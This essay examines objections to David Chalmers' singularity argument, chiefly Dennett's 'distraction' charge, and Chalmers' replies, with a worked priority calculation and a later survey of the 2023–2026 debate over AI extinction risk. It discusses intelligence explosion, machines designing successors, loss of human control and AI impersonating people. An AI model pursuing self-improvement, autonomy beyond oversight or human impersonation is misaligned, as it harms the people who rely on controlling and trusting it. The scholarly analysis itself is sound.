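# Dismissals of the Singularity Argument: Dennett, Bringsjord, Greenfield and Chalmers' Replies

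## What did Chalmers argue, and who answered him?

A singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise to far-greater-than-human intelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued premise by premise that this will happen within centuries unless something prevents it. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and, in 2012, two issues of responses. Several critics, there and elsewhere, objected to the subject itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the singularity a distraction from a nearer danger. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello held that people who believe in it do so on faith. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that the argument neglects how brains work. Whether these objections damage Chalmers'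 case depends on exactly what he claimed, which was less than many people who use the word "singularity" claim.

### Good's argument and the academic silence

The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

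The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983. Some people have since used it for any technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences, and others for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses it only for Good's mechanism, in which intelligent systems design more intelligent successors. He distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors help to design still faster processors. Either could happen without the other, and in his argument speed matters mainly as a reason to expect the later steps to go quickly.

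Academics had mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good was eminent, but few appreciated his article at the time, and the discussion moved to Internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers names a few exceptions, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. He guesses that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" put scholars off, and he calls their resistance a shame. He argues that an intelligence explosion could end disease and poverty, or it could end the human race, so even a small chance of one would justify some thought about how to influence the outcome. He adds that the subject raises hard questions about intelligence, value and personal identity that philosophers should want to discuss anyway.

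The practical reason is separate from the argument that a singularity will happen. Someone could doubt the argument's premises and still agree that a small chance of a singularity deserves some attention, or find the premises plausible but think other matters should come first.

### The argument and its small print

Chalmers begins by fixing three labels. "AI" means artificial intelligence of at least human level, which he equates with an average human. "AI+" means artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human lies beyond a mouse. With these in hand the argument runs:

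1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls the first three lines of the argument the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. The conclusion follows from them, so anyone who denies it must deny at least one premise.

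"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, so it also means roughly "within centuries", with an extra century or so allowed. Chalmers kept these terms loose because he did not want to defend specific dates, as earlier forecasters had. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Forecasts from hardware trends seemed to Chalmers a poor guide because he thought the bottleneck was software. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the probability of it before 2100 somewhere above one-half. Showing only that AI is decades away therefore does not refute the equivalence premise.

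A defeater, in the phrase "absent defeaters", is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational: people might not want to build such machines, governments might forbid it, or the machines themselves might decline to build successors. Chalmers points out that he does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity. That definition would make his conclusion almost trivial. If humans simply lack the ability to build AI, the first premise is false, even with the defeater clause. He concedes that the distinction between a defeater and a missing capacity is sometimes unclear, since a lack of resources might count as a circumstance that blocks a capacity or as a sign that the capacity never existed.

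Because of the clause, a person can accept the whole argument and still expect no singularity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz came close to this position in 2012, suggesting that humanity will probably be destroyed before it reaches AI++. In his reply to the commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers disputed some of Prinz's reasoning but said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

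### The reasons for the premises

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its intelligent behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts; that people will be able to emulate this machine before long; and that an emulation of it would be AI. Philosophers had already attacked each step. John Lucas, using Gödel's theorem, and Roger Penrose argued that the human mind does something no ordinary computer can do. Chalmers answers that his argument does not require the AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some exotic physical process, engineers might use it too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a thinker might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone,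 since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. He takes more seriously the possibility that some nonphysical process, which nobody could emulate, helps to drive human behaviour. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

Evolution provides a second argument for the same premise. It produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. By 2012 Chalmers had grown more cautious about this argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised the problem of observer selection. Intelligent creatures will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers still thought the argument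 worth taking seriously, but he made it secondary to the argument from emulation.

The extension premise rests on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since people can't easily adjust it to produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible, because engineers routinely improve programs and learning algorithms after the first version works. If one of these methods produces AI, further work on it should produce AI+. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is at the limit of what is possible or of what humans can build. Chalmers finds this implausible but grants that it is a coherent objection.

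The argument has two weak points. The first is that emulation, Chalmers' leading argument for the first premise, is not clearly extendible. He acknowledges that past a certain point, a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He argues that emulated brains would still help people find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers experiment on them. That is reasonable, but it is an extra claim, and the argument depends on it more once evolution becomes his secondary argument for that premise. The second weak point is the size of the step from AI, which starts at the level of an average person, to AI+, which begins above the most intelligent person. A method might be easy to improve up to the level of a good chemist and then stall, in which case it would be extendible in the ordinary sense without ever reaching AI+.

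Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that each system AIₙ can create a successor AIₙ₊₁ whose intelligence exceeds its own by at least δ. Then, absent defeaters, the series continues and reaches AI++ after enough steps. The proof depends on this supposition, which Chalmers derives from a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

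A little arithmetic shows how much the thesis matters if δ is treated as a ratio, as Chalmers suggests. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the series reaches it in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain will never pass about 21 per cent, however long the series runs.

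Chalmers treats diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural objection to his argument. He replies that small differences between human designers can lead to large differences in what they design. On this view, Alan Turing was not far above the average human in ability, yet he designed a computer while the average human designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it covers a single step, showing that a modest advantage in the designer can greatly improve the product. The thesis also requires each product to be a better designer than its maker. Chalmers softens this requirement by noting that the thesis has to hold only for some class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. He also notes that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects.

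### What he asked of his opponents

Chalmers says he is not trying to give knockdown arguments. He numbers his premises so that readers can see what an opponent must deny in order to reject the conclusion, and what denying it would commit them to. Two years later, he said he wanted anyone who rejects the singularity to be clear about which arguments and which premises they reject. He thought he had only partly succeeded, because some of the sceptics never really engaged with the arguments.

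The 2010 paper also lists places where the process might fail. Intelligence might not build on itself in the way the proportionality thesis requires. A capacity that does build on itself, such as programming skill, might bring few other interesting abilities with it. Or the capacities might exist but go unused because of a defeater. Chalmers asks opponents to say which of these they have in mind, and asks proponents to show that none will occur. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely thing to stop a singularity.

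This is a fair rule for debate, but it applies only to those who reject the conclusion. Someone who declines to discuss the matter doesn't need to tell Chalmers which premise they reject. They do need to give a reason for declining, and that reason must be judged by a different test.

### The symposium and the fideism chapter

Uziel Awret recalls in *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers discussed Chalmers' lecture on the singularity at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, and agreed that it would suit a special issue. Awret became guest editor, and the invited and submitted commentaries filled two issues. The first carried fourteen articles, including those by Dennett and Greenfield. Awret announced ten authors for the second, and the later addition of Selmer Bringsjord and the philosopher Eric Steinhart brought the total to 26 contributions.

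By Chalmers' tally the contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers, with one representative each from a string of other fields. Greenfield was the only neuroscientist. He also sorted the articles by attitude:

- About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely: those by Kurzweil, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler.
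- About eleven leaned that way or discussed the possibility with sympathy.
- Three were mildly sceptical, deflating the idea without quite saying that it will not happen: Dennett, Hanson and Prinz.
- About seven were wholeheartedly sceptical: Bringsjord, Greenfield, the AI researchers Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky.

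These figures add up to 25 because they leave out an article on consciousness by the philosopher Richard Brown, who appears in none of the four groups. Fifteen of the 25 were at least sympathetic, so the count shows little of the academic resistance Chalmers had complained about. We can infer little from this about academics in general, because a call for commentaries on the singularity will tend to attract people who find it interesting. Only about twelve of the articles focused mainly on whether there will be a singularity or AI at all. Dennett (2012), in *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, for instance, wrote mostly about Chalmers' views on consciousness.

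Selmer Bringsjord's contribution to the journal symposium, "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle", argues from the theory of computation. The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith appears in a different paper, "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", which he wrote with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without adequate support from reason or evidence. The paper is a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, which Springer dated 2012 and released in April 2013. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a contents page on the website of Steinhart, one of the book's editors, lists it as chapter 19, in a part headed "Skepticism", with a response by Vinge. The two papers are easy to confuse because their titles are similar, but Chalmers' 2012 reply answers only the one in the journal.

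### Four kinds of reply

A critic can do four different things with an argument like this one, and they leave different amounts of it intact.

The most direct response is to deny a premise, since the argument fails if any premise is false. In his journal paper, Bringsjord argued that ordinary computing machines can never create machines of a more powerful computational class, and that one of the premises must therefore be false.

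A critic can also attack the support for a premise without claiming that the premise is false. Plotnitsky did this when he suggested that the brain and its evolutionary history may be too complex for anyone to reproduce in the time allowed. As Awret summarises him, the emulation and evolution arguments fail to convince us that AI is coming soon. After such an attack, the premise may still be true, but its defender needs to give a better reason to believe it. Shulman and Bostrom, whom Chalmers counts as sympathetic, used the same method when they raised the observer-selection problem. The fideism chapter does too, since it accuses believers in the Singularity of lacking adequate grounds but leaves open whether the Singularity will occur.

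Hanson (2012), in *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict*, accepted Chalmers' conclusion but considered it insignificant. He agreed that civilisation should expect vastly increased mental capacities within centuries, but held that this follows from extending historical trends, so Chalmers' analysis adds little. His blog post *Chalmers Reply #2* complained that Chalmers "didn't say much beyond what we should have already known". Chalmers replied that the trends are too slow. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would give some 90 points in 300 years. That might be enough for AI+, but it is far less than the distance between a human and a mouse. Cultural and economic growth is a stronger candidate, but he saw little reason to expect it to cover that distance within centuries either. Even if Hanson were right about the trends, Chalmers' conclusion would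 still be true, and the complaint would only concern the paper's value.

The remaining option is to reject the topic by arguing that people should be thinking about something else. A critic can do this without taking a view on any premise, and can combine it with the other kinds of reply. McDermott attacked the case for the amplification premise in some detail and also held that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important subjects. Dennett wanted people to think about our dependence on the Internet instead.

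## Why did Dennett think the singularity a poor use of attention?

Dennett spent little of his ten-page paper *The Mystery of David Chalmers* on the singularity. It opens with praise so lavish that few readers will take it at face value. Dennett calls Chalmers' article beautifully organised, scholarly and fair, "an exercise of sweet reasonableness", and also "a cunningly devised intellectual trap". He compares it to a detective story in which every line turns out to matter, says Agatha Christie never built a tighter one, and adds "Bravo, Dave". This joking praise leads to his main claim, that the hidden subject of Chalmers' article is consciousness.

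Dennett had not thought the singularity worth his time, and he reports that the first thirty-odd pages of Chalmers' article did not change his mind. Goebel (2024), in *Dualism (5)*, a chapter of an online book about the mind, quotes his verdict at length. "Life is short," Dennett writes, "and there are many serious problems to worry about." He calls the subject "a singularly imprudent pastime", however cautious it may look, because it draws attention away from a far more serious threat that has already arrived. He says people have become "enslaved" by the internet, which he considers much less wonderful than the singularity.

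Dennett uses the word "imprudent" to respond directly to Chalmers' practical reason for studying so unlikely an event. He argues that a prudent person would focus on the nearer danger.

### The case for worrying about the internet

Dennett makes his case mostly by asking questions. He asks how many governments, companies and other institutions have a plan for continuing their most important activities if the internet crashes. He also asks how oil companies would get fuel to their local distributors, how banks would conduct transactions, how hospitals would update their records, and even how the local cinema would let people know what is playing. He grants that engineers have made the internet decentralised and robust, but he still considers it fragile. He thinks "we are all toast" without it, since it has become "the planet's nervous system".

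The questions show how widely people depend on the internet, but not how likely it is to fail or for how long. Goebel shares Dennett's low opinion of the singularity but thinks the global internet would be very hard to bring down. He sees dependence on it as no more troubling than dependence on the electric grid. A rare solar superflare could knock out the grid, though people have at least begun to prepare for that.

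Dennett's comparison also needs an estimate of the danger from the singularity, but he only hints at one. He writes that the internet threat "shows no sign of being an idle fantasy", which implies that the singularity does. If the singularity is an idle fantasy, almost anything deserves more attention. But Chalmers had argued that it is not, and he complains that Dennett engages with the premises of that argument "just for a moment". Chalmers finds only one concrete objection in Dennett's paper, that any human measure of intelligence will be too human-centred. That objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence", not what people should spend their time on.

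Dennett had accused Chalmers of misdirecting people before. Chalmers' best-known distinction separates the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of why any of it comes with conscious experience. Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, called this distinction "a major misdirector of attention" and an "illusion-generator". He thought it was itself a mistake, so that anyone who relied on it would go wrong about consciousness. His charge in 2012 is different, because on his view someone could reason faultlessly about the singularity and still be wasting their time.

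### The turn to consciousness

Most of Dennett's paper is about a view that plays a small part in Chalmers' article. Chalmers holds that consciousness is a "further fact", meaning that someone could know everything about the physical processes in a brain without knowing what its owner feels, or whether they feel anything. Dennett denies that there is any such gap, a position Chalmers calls type-A materialism.

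In his introduction to the symposium, Awret explains that Dennett tries to use one of Chalmers' earlier thought experiments against him. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If silicon could not support consciousness, the person's experience would have to fade or flicker while they went on describing it as vivid. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe and concludes that a suitably organised machine would be conscious. Dennett likes the argument and wonders why it does not make Chalmers a materialist.

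Chalmers answers that the thought experiment shows only that chips and neurons are on a par. If it is puzzling how chips could give rise to experience, it is just as puzzling how neurons do. It will therefore not change anyone's mind about whether the gap exists. This seems right, because the thought experiment compares two kinds of hardware and doesn't address how either relates to experience.

Dennett offers seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers will not give up his view, among them faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers calls these "hopeless". He thinks they plainly do not fit the many other people inside and outside philosophy who share his reasons, including Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Chalmers also says Dennett misquoted him as claiming that there is no point in presenting him with counterarguments because none could shake his intuition. He says he very much likes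 counterarguments, provided they do not assume what they set out to prove. In a footnote, he apologises for not citing Dennett's 1978 story "Where Am I?" when he discussed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer.

None of this affects the argument for a singularity. Chalmers says that his views about consciousness play "only a marginal role" in the article, and he is right, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. If Dennett were right about consciousness, AI++ would be no less likely. His materialism slightly supports the equivalence premise, since it implies that the brain has nothing a machine could not in principle reproduce.

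### Two versions of the priority argument

The rest of Dennett's case is a priority argument, which holds that people should not discuss a topic because other topics matter more. According to Chalmers, McDermott (2012) also makes one in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, citing environmental catastrophe and nuclear war where Dennett cites the internet. Chalmers answers the two critics together.

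In its weak form, the argument is that the singularity does not matter because the internet matters more. Chalmers says the fallacy hardly needs pointing out. Heart disease kills more people than cancer, but nobody concludes that cancer research is pointless. If the inference were valid, only the most important subject in the world would deserve discussion.

The strong form starts from scarcity:

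1. Attention is limited, so an hour spent on the singularity is an hour not spent on dependence on the internet.
2. The next hour spent on the internet would prevent more harm than the next hour spent on the singularity.
3. People should spend their time where it prevents the most harm.
4. Therefore the next hour should go to the internet.

Dennett did not set out his reasoning this way, but his remark that life is short fits the strong form much better than the weak one. The strong form commits no fallacy and, unlike the weak form, allows that the singularity matters a good deal. Its success depends on the word "next" in its second line.

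### A hundred people

The second part of Chalmers' reply addresses the strong form. He says that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, it is "pretty clearly" a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now. Thousands of people could still think about the internet and millions about the environment, as he says they already do. He admits that the hundred might not improve the outcome, but adds that nobody can make a reasoned judgment about whether they would "without doing a good bit of thinking first".

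He gives no calculation for the figure of a hundred, but a rough one is easy. Suppose, for illustration, that one singularity in ten would kill everyone. A 1% chance of a singularity is then a 0.1% chance of extinction, or about seven million expected deaths in a world of seven billion people. If a hundred people could lower that risk by one part in ten thousand, they would save about 700 lives in expectation, which compares well with most things a hundred academics might do. But a similar calculation might favour Dennett's topic, because a long internet failure that cut off fuel, money and medical records could also kill a great many people. So the calculation shows that the singularity deserves some attention, but not that it deserves the next hour more than Dennett's topic does.

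To compare the two topics, we need to know how much good one more person would do on each, which usually falls as more people join. If each doubling of the number of people working on a danger removes the same amount of expected harm, the next person adds roughly *w*/*n*, where *n* is the number already working on it and *w* is a weight that combines how bad the danger is, how likely it is and how much anyone can do about it. Suppose the singularity has a weight of only 1, while dependence on the internet has a weight of 100 and, in line with Chalmers' "thousands", 5,000 people working on it. One more person working on internet dependence would then add 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02.

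| People already working on the singularity | Value of one more person there | Value of one more person on the internet | Better place for the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | The singularity |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No difference |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | The internet |

The weak form fails badly here, because the singularity still deserves the first fifty people despite having a hundredth of the weight. Following the strong form would be a mistake if ten people were working on the singularity, but correct if a hundred were. On these numbers Chalmers' hundred is twice the right number, though it would be exactly right if the singularity had a weight of 2. His reply therefore answers the strong form only for a small group, and how small depends on weights that neither he nor his critics tried to estimate.

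The comparison also depends on whom one counts. Chalmers counts thousands of people who think about the internet, but Dennett asked how many have a plan for its collapse, which is a much smaller group. If only 50 people work on that, the next one adds 100 ÷ 50, or 2, whereas even a second person working on the singularity would add only about 1. Dennett's choice of danger is therefore shrewder than McDermott's, because the next person can add little even to work on an enormous danger if enough people are already doing it. Suppose that environmental catastrophe has a weight of 10,000 and that two million people already work on it. The next person there adds 0.005, which is half what the next person would add on the singularity with a hundred people already at work.

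The example assumes that early work on a problem does the most good, which could be wrong. Perhaps nothing anyone does now will affect a singularity two centuries away, in which case its weight is zero and even the first person wastes their time. Chalmers' remark that people must think before they can judge is a fair answer at the beginning, but it becomes less convincing if the hundred think for decades and find nothing useful to do.

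The weight could also be tiny because a singularity is very improbable, but then the priority argument is no longer independent of the argument it was meant to avoid. A critic would need a reason to think a singularity improbable, and the obvious candidates are the ones Chalmers asked his opponents to state, either a doubtful premise or a likely defeater. McDermott was better placed than Dennett here because he also attacked the case for the amplification premise. Had that attack succeeded, he could have used it to justify a low weight.

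Dennett's word "deflects" adds a factual claim that neither form of the argument contains, that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. A person who writes about the singularity may take up readers' time as well as their own. Suppose that each such writer draws *k* people away from working on the dangers of the internet. With ten people already at work on the singularity, the next adds 0.10 there and subtracts 0.02 × *k* elsewhere, so they do net harm only if *k* is greater than 5. A famous philosopher might draw away far more than five people, or none if the readers would otherwise have been reading about something else. Experiments on attention might settle this.

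Philosophers of mind who stop working on the singularity will probably write other philosophy papers instead, since few of them know how to keep a hospital running without a network. Dennett himself, after ranking the internet far above the singularity, devoted most of the rest of his paper to why Chalmers is not a materialist. This does not refute his ranking, but it casts doubt on the first line of the strong form, which treats attention as a single pool that people can redirect at will.

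### From a fragile internet to clueless machines

Dennett returned to the subject three years later in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, an essay for the website Edge (Dennett, 2015). He described the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over the world, though Chalmers' definition does not include a takeover. He listed Chalmers, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the idea's "illustrious converts". An urban legend, he wrote, combines "a certain scientific plausibility" with a punch line that makes people shudder. These two features may explain why the idea spreads, but they are not evidence that it is false, because true warnings, such as those about asteroids, can have them too.

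The essay repeats the claim that the singularity is a distraction, but from a different danger. Dennett now fears that people are about to hand control of civilisation to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step towards this makes sense at the time. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and a GPS system keeps track of its owner's location better than the owner does. If a diagnostic program outperforms human experts, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett sees nothing wrong with this as long as people keep up their own skills and don't delude themselves about how much the machines understand. He doubts that they will meet either condition. People have credited programs with too much understanding since Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program.

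Dennett still says the internet could crash "any day" and lead people to destroy society within a few days, but he now treats such a crash as one example of a wider problem. He says "the real danger" is machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards" and hold authority far beyond their competence.

Dennett made much the same point in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), but added a reason for giving the singularity little weight. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes him as saying that a singularity is possible in principle, but that the task is "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult than the cheerleaders have claimed". How much this counts against Chalmers depends on which cheerleaders Dennett meant. It is a serious objection to Kurzweil's early date but a weaker one to Chalmers, who allowed that a singularity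 might take centuries.

### The bridge across the Atlantic

*Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) contains the transcript of a debate between Dennett and Chalmers, held before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn in March 2019. Dennett began by saying he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said, "although I wouldn't put the emphases where he does". He agreed that conscious AI is possible, since people are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots". He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build but will not in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be foolish. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, he argued, and artificial ones would be "not so wonderful". He thought people should want "smart tools" rather than artificial colleagues.

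In Chalmers' terms, the bridge example describes a motivational defeater, so Dennett could accept the argument and still expect never to see AI++. His reason is also too narrow, because it explains why nobody would bother to build a *conscious* agent. Chalmers' argument requires only machines that behave with great intelligence, conscious or not, so a very capable tool would count.

Chalmers found Dennett's vision beautiful but doubted that it was realistic. In that vision, the machine recommends a route, as Google Maps does, and a human decides whether to follow it. Chalmers pointed out that Tesla had already added a button that lets the car follow the route itself, at least on some roads. He expected much stronger pressure to let machines act on their own in finance and war, where people react more slowly than a rival's machines. An army might begin with a system that advises soldiers about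 targets, and then find in a serious conflict that it can't wait for the soldiers to decide.

The car example shows people giving a machine more control, but it does not show that anyone will build AI++. It still weakens the comparison with the bridge, because nobody gains anything by building the first tenth of a bridge across the Atlantic, whereas each small increase in a machine's autonomy can be worth making on its own. Dennett had made this point himself in 2015, when he called each step towards dependence an offer people can't refuse. If such offers lead people to trust incompetent machines, they should also lead people to build more competent ones. Dennett conceded that Chalmers had raised "a real and important issue" about how much autonomy people want machines to have, and answered that nobody should want to give them complete autonomy. This advice does not address Chalmers' prediction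 about what people will do.

### Counterfeit people and the extinction statement

In the same debate Dennett complained that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, had put "a premium on deception". He wanted people to condemn programs that seem more human than they are, and had already proposed in his 2017 book that the makers of an AI that impersonates a human should go to jail. By 2023 this had become his main concern. That May he warned in an essay for *The Atlantic* that creating "counterfeit digital people" could destroy civilisation. In extracts in *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he calls counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argues that they would destroy trust and exploit people's fears until citizens either accept manipulation or stop paying attention, and that democracy cannot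 survive either. He wanted laws against making them or passing them along, a watermark like the pattern that stops people from copying banknotes, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables it.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay "alarmist" and remarked on how scathing Dennett was about the AI community, where he had many admirers. The essay goes further than Dennett's earlier statements when it warns that people could really lose control of these systems because "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce", and evolution is not confined to living things. Eight years earlier, he had counted the fear of losing control of AI among the makings of an urban legend. He still does not predict an intelligence explosion. Programs could spread and change in ways that nobody intended, much as viruses do, without any generation being more intelligent than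 the last.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dennett also signed, and his name is directly below Chalmers' in the list of signatories to the *Statement on AI Risk*. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

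The signature does not show that Dennett had accepted Chalmers' argument. The sentence he signed does not mention superintelligence or machines that design their successors, and someone could sign it out of fear of counterfeit people alone. From 2015 to 2023 Dennett consistently thought the danger came from machines that understand little and people who trust them too much. His view of how bad the outcome could be did change, and perhaps also his view of what deserved attention. The signatories agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nuclear war was one of the subjects McDermott had wanted people to think about instead.

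## Does talk of a distant danger draw attention from present ones?

Dennett offered no evidence that talk of the singularity draws people's attention away from nearer dangers, and for years nobody collected any. The same complaint became common in 2023, when critics said that warnings about human extinction from AI distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Those warnings cover more than Chalmers' singularity, since someone might use AI to make a biological weapon without any intelligence explosion. But both complaints depend on the same factual claim, that people who hear about a remote and enormous danger pay less attention to a nearer one.

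### What the claim predicts

If talk of extinction draws attention from present dangers, we should expect people who hear it to care less about biased software and lost jobs, foundations to give less money to groups that work on those problems, and legislatures to pass fewer laws about them. The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, not with what happened before. Suppose donations to such groups rise from $100 million to $150 million while AI is in the news, but would have risen to $180 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. The distraction claim is then true, even though donations went up by half.

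Concern about a distant danger could also take time and money from present ones without making people worry about them less. A committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on deepfakes, but its members can still worry about both. Some psychologists hold that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one threat means less about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 to test this idea and a similar one about attention. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about climate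 change had fallen. Other researchers found a fall in worry, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed.

If AI works the same way, a survey could find people as worried as ever about present harms even while they read less about them, fund less work on them and pass fewer laws to address them. But the analogy may fail because a pandemic and a warming climate are separate problems, whereas an article about AI killing everyone might lead readers to ask what AI is doing now.

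### The critics' case

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both. According to an essay in Undark, people can care about both in theory, but in practice "money and attention are finite". That is true, but the two concerns may overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society divided by disinformation would presumably cope badly with a pandemic. Some work on present harms would then also help prevent extinction.

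The dispute resumed in September 2026, after a young researcher named Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. That month the science writer Philip Ball made the charge of distraction in the title of his article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) makes a different argument, that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. This is close to Dennett's later fear of clueless machines with too much authority, and it would do harm even if no attention had been diverted from present problems.

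A more serious version of the claim is about who sets the agenda. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate", and that journalists rarely question its insiders. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that a company could shape the law without writing it, by influencing which risks get attention, whose expertise counts and which remedies look feasible. Officials who take their questions from the industry may ask how to control a future superintelligence but never ask who approved the system they already use, or who checks its outputs.

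This is plausible even if the public doesn't stop caring about anything, since it would be enough for a few hundred officials, editors and funders to shift their attention. Critics often add that companies want this result. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), thinks they are telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Even if she is right about the motive, the companies may not succeed in distracting people.

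### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drew on opinion pieces, blog posts and interviews to reconstruct the critics' reasoning:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation; it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
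2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they know of no evidence that the warnings caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people. Even if the warnings did increase investment, the money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

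Executives, academics and civil society groups are all prominent in policy debates, and executives had power and money before anyone discussed extinction. Tobacco and energy executives typically used their power to play down risks. Swoboda and colleagues also see little sign that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, the chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Politicians also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

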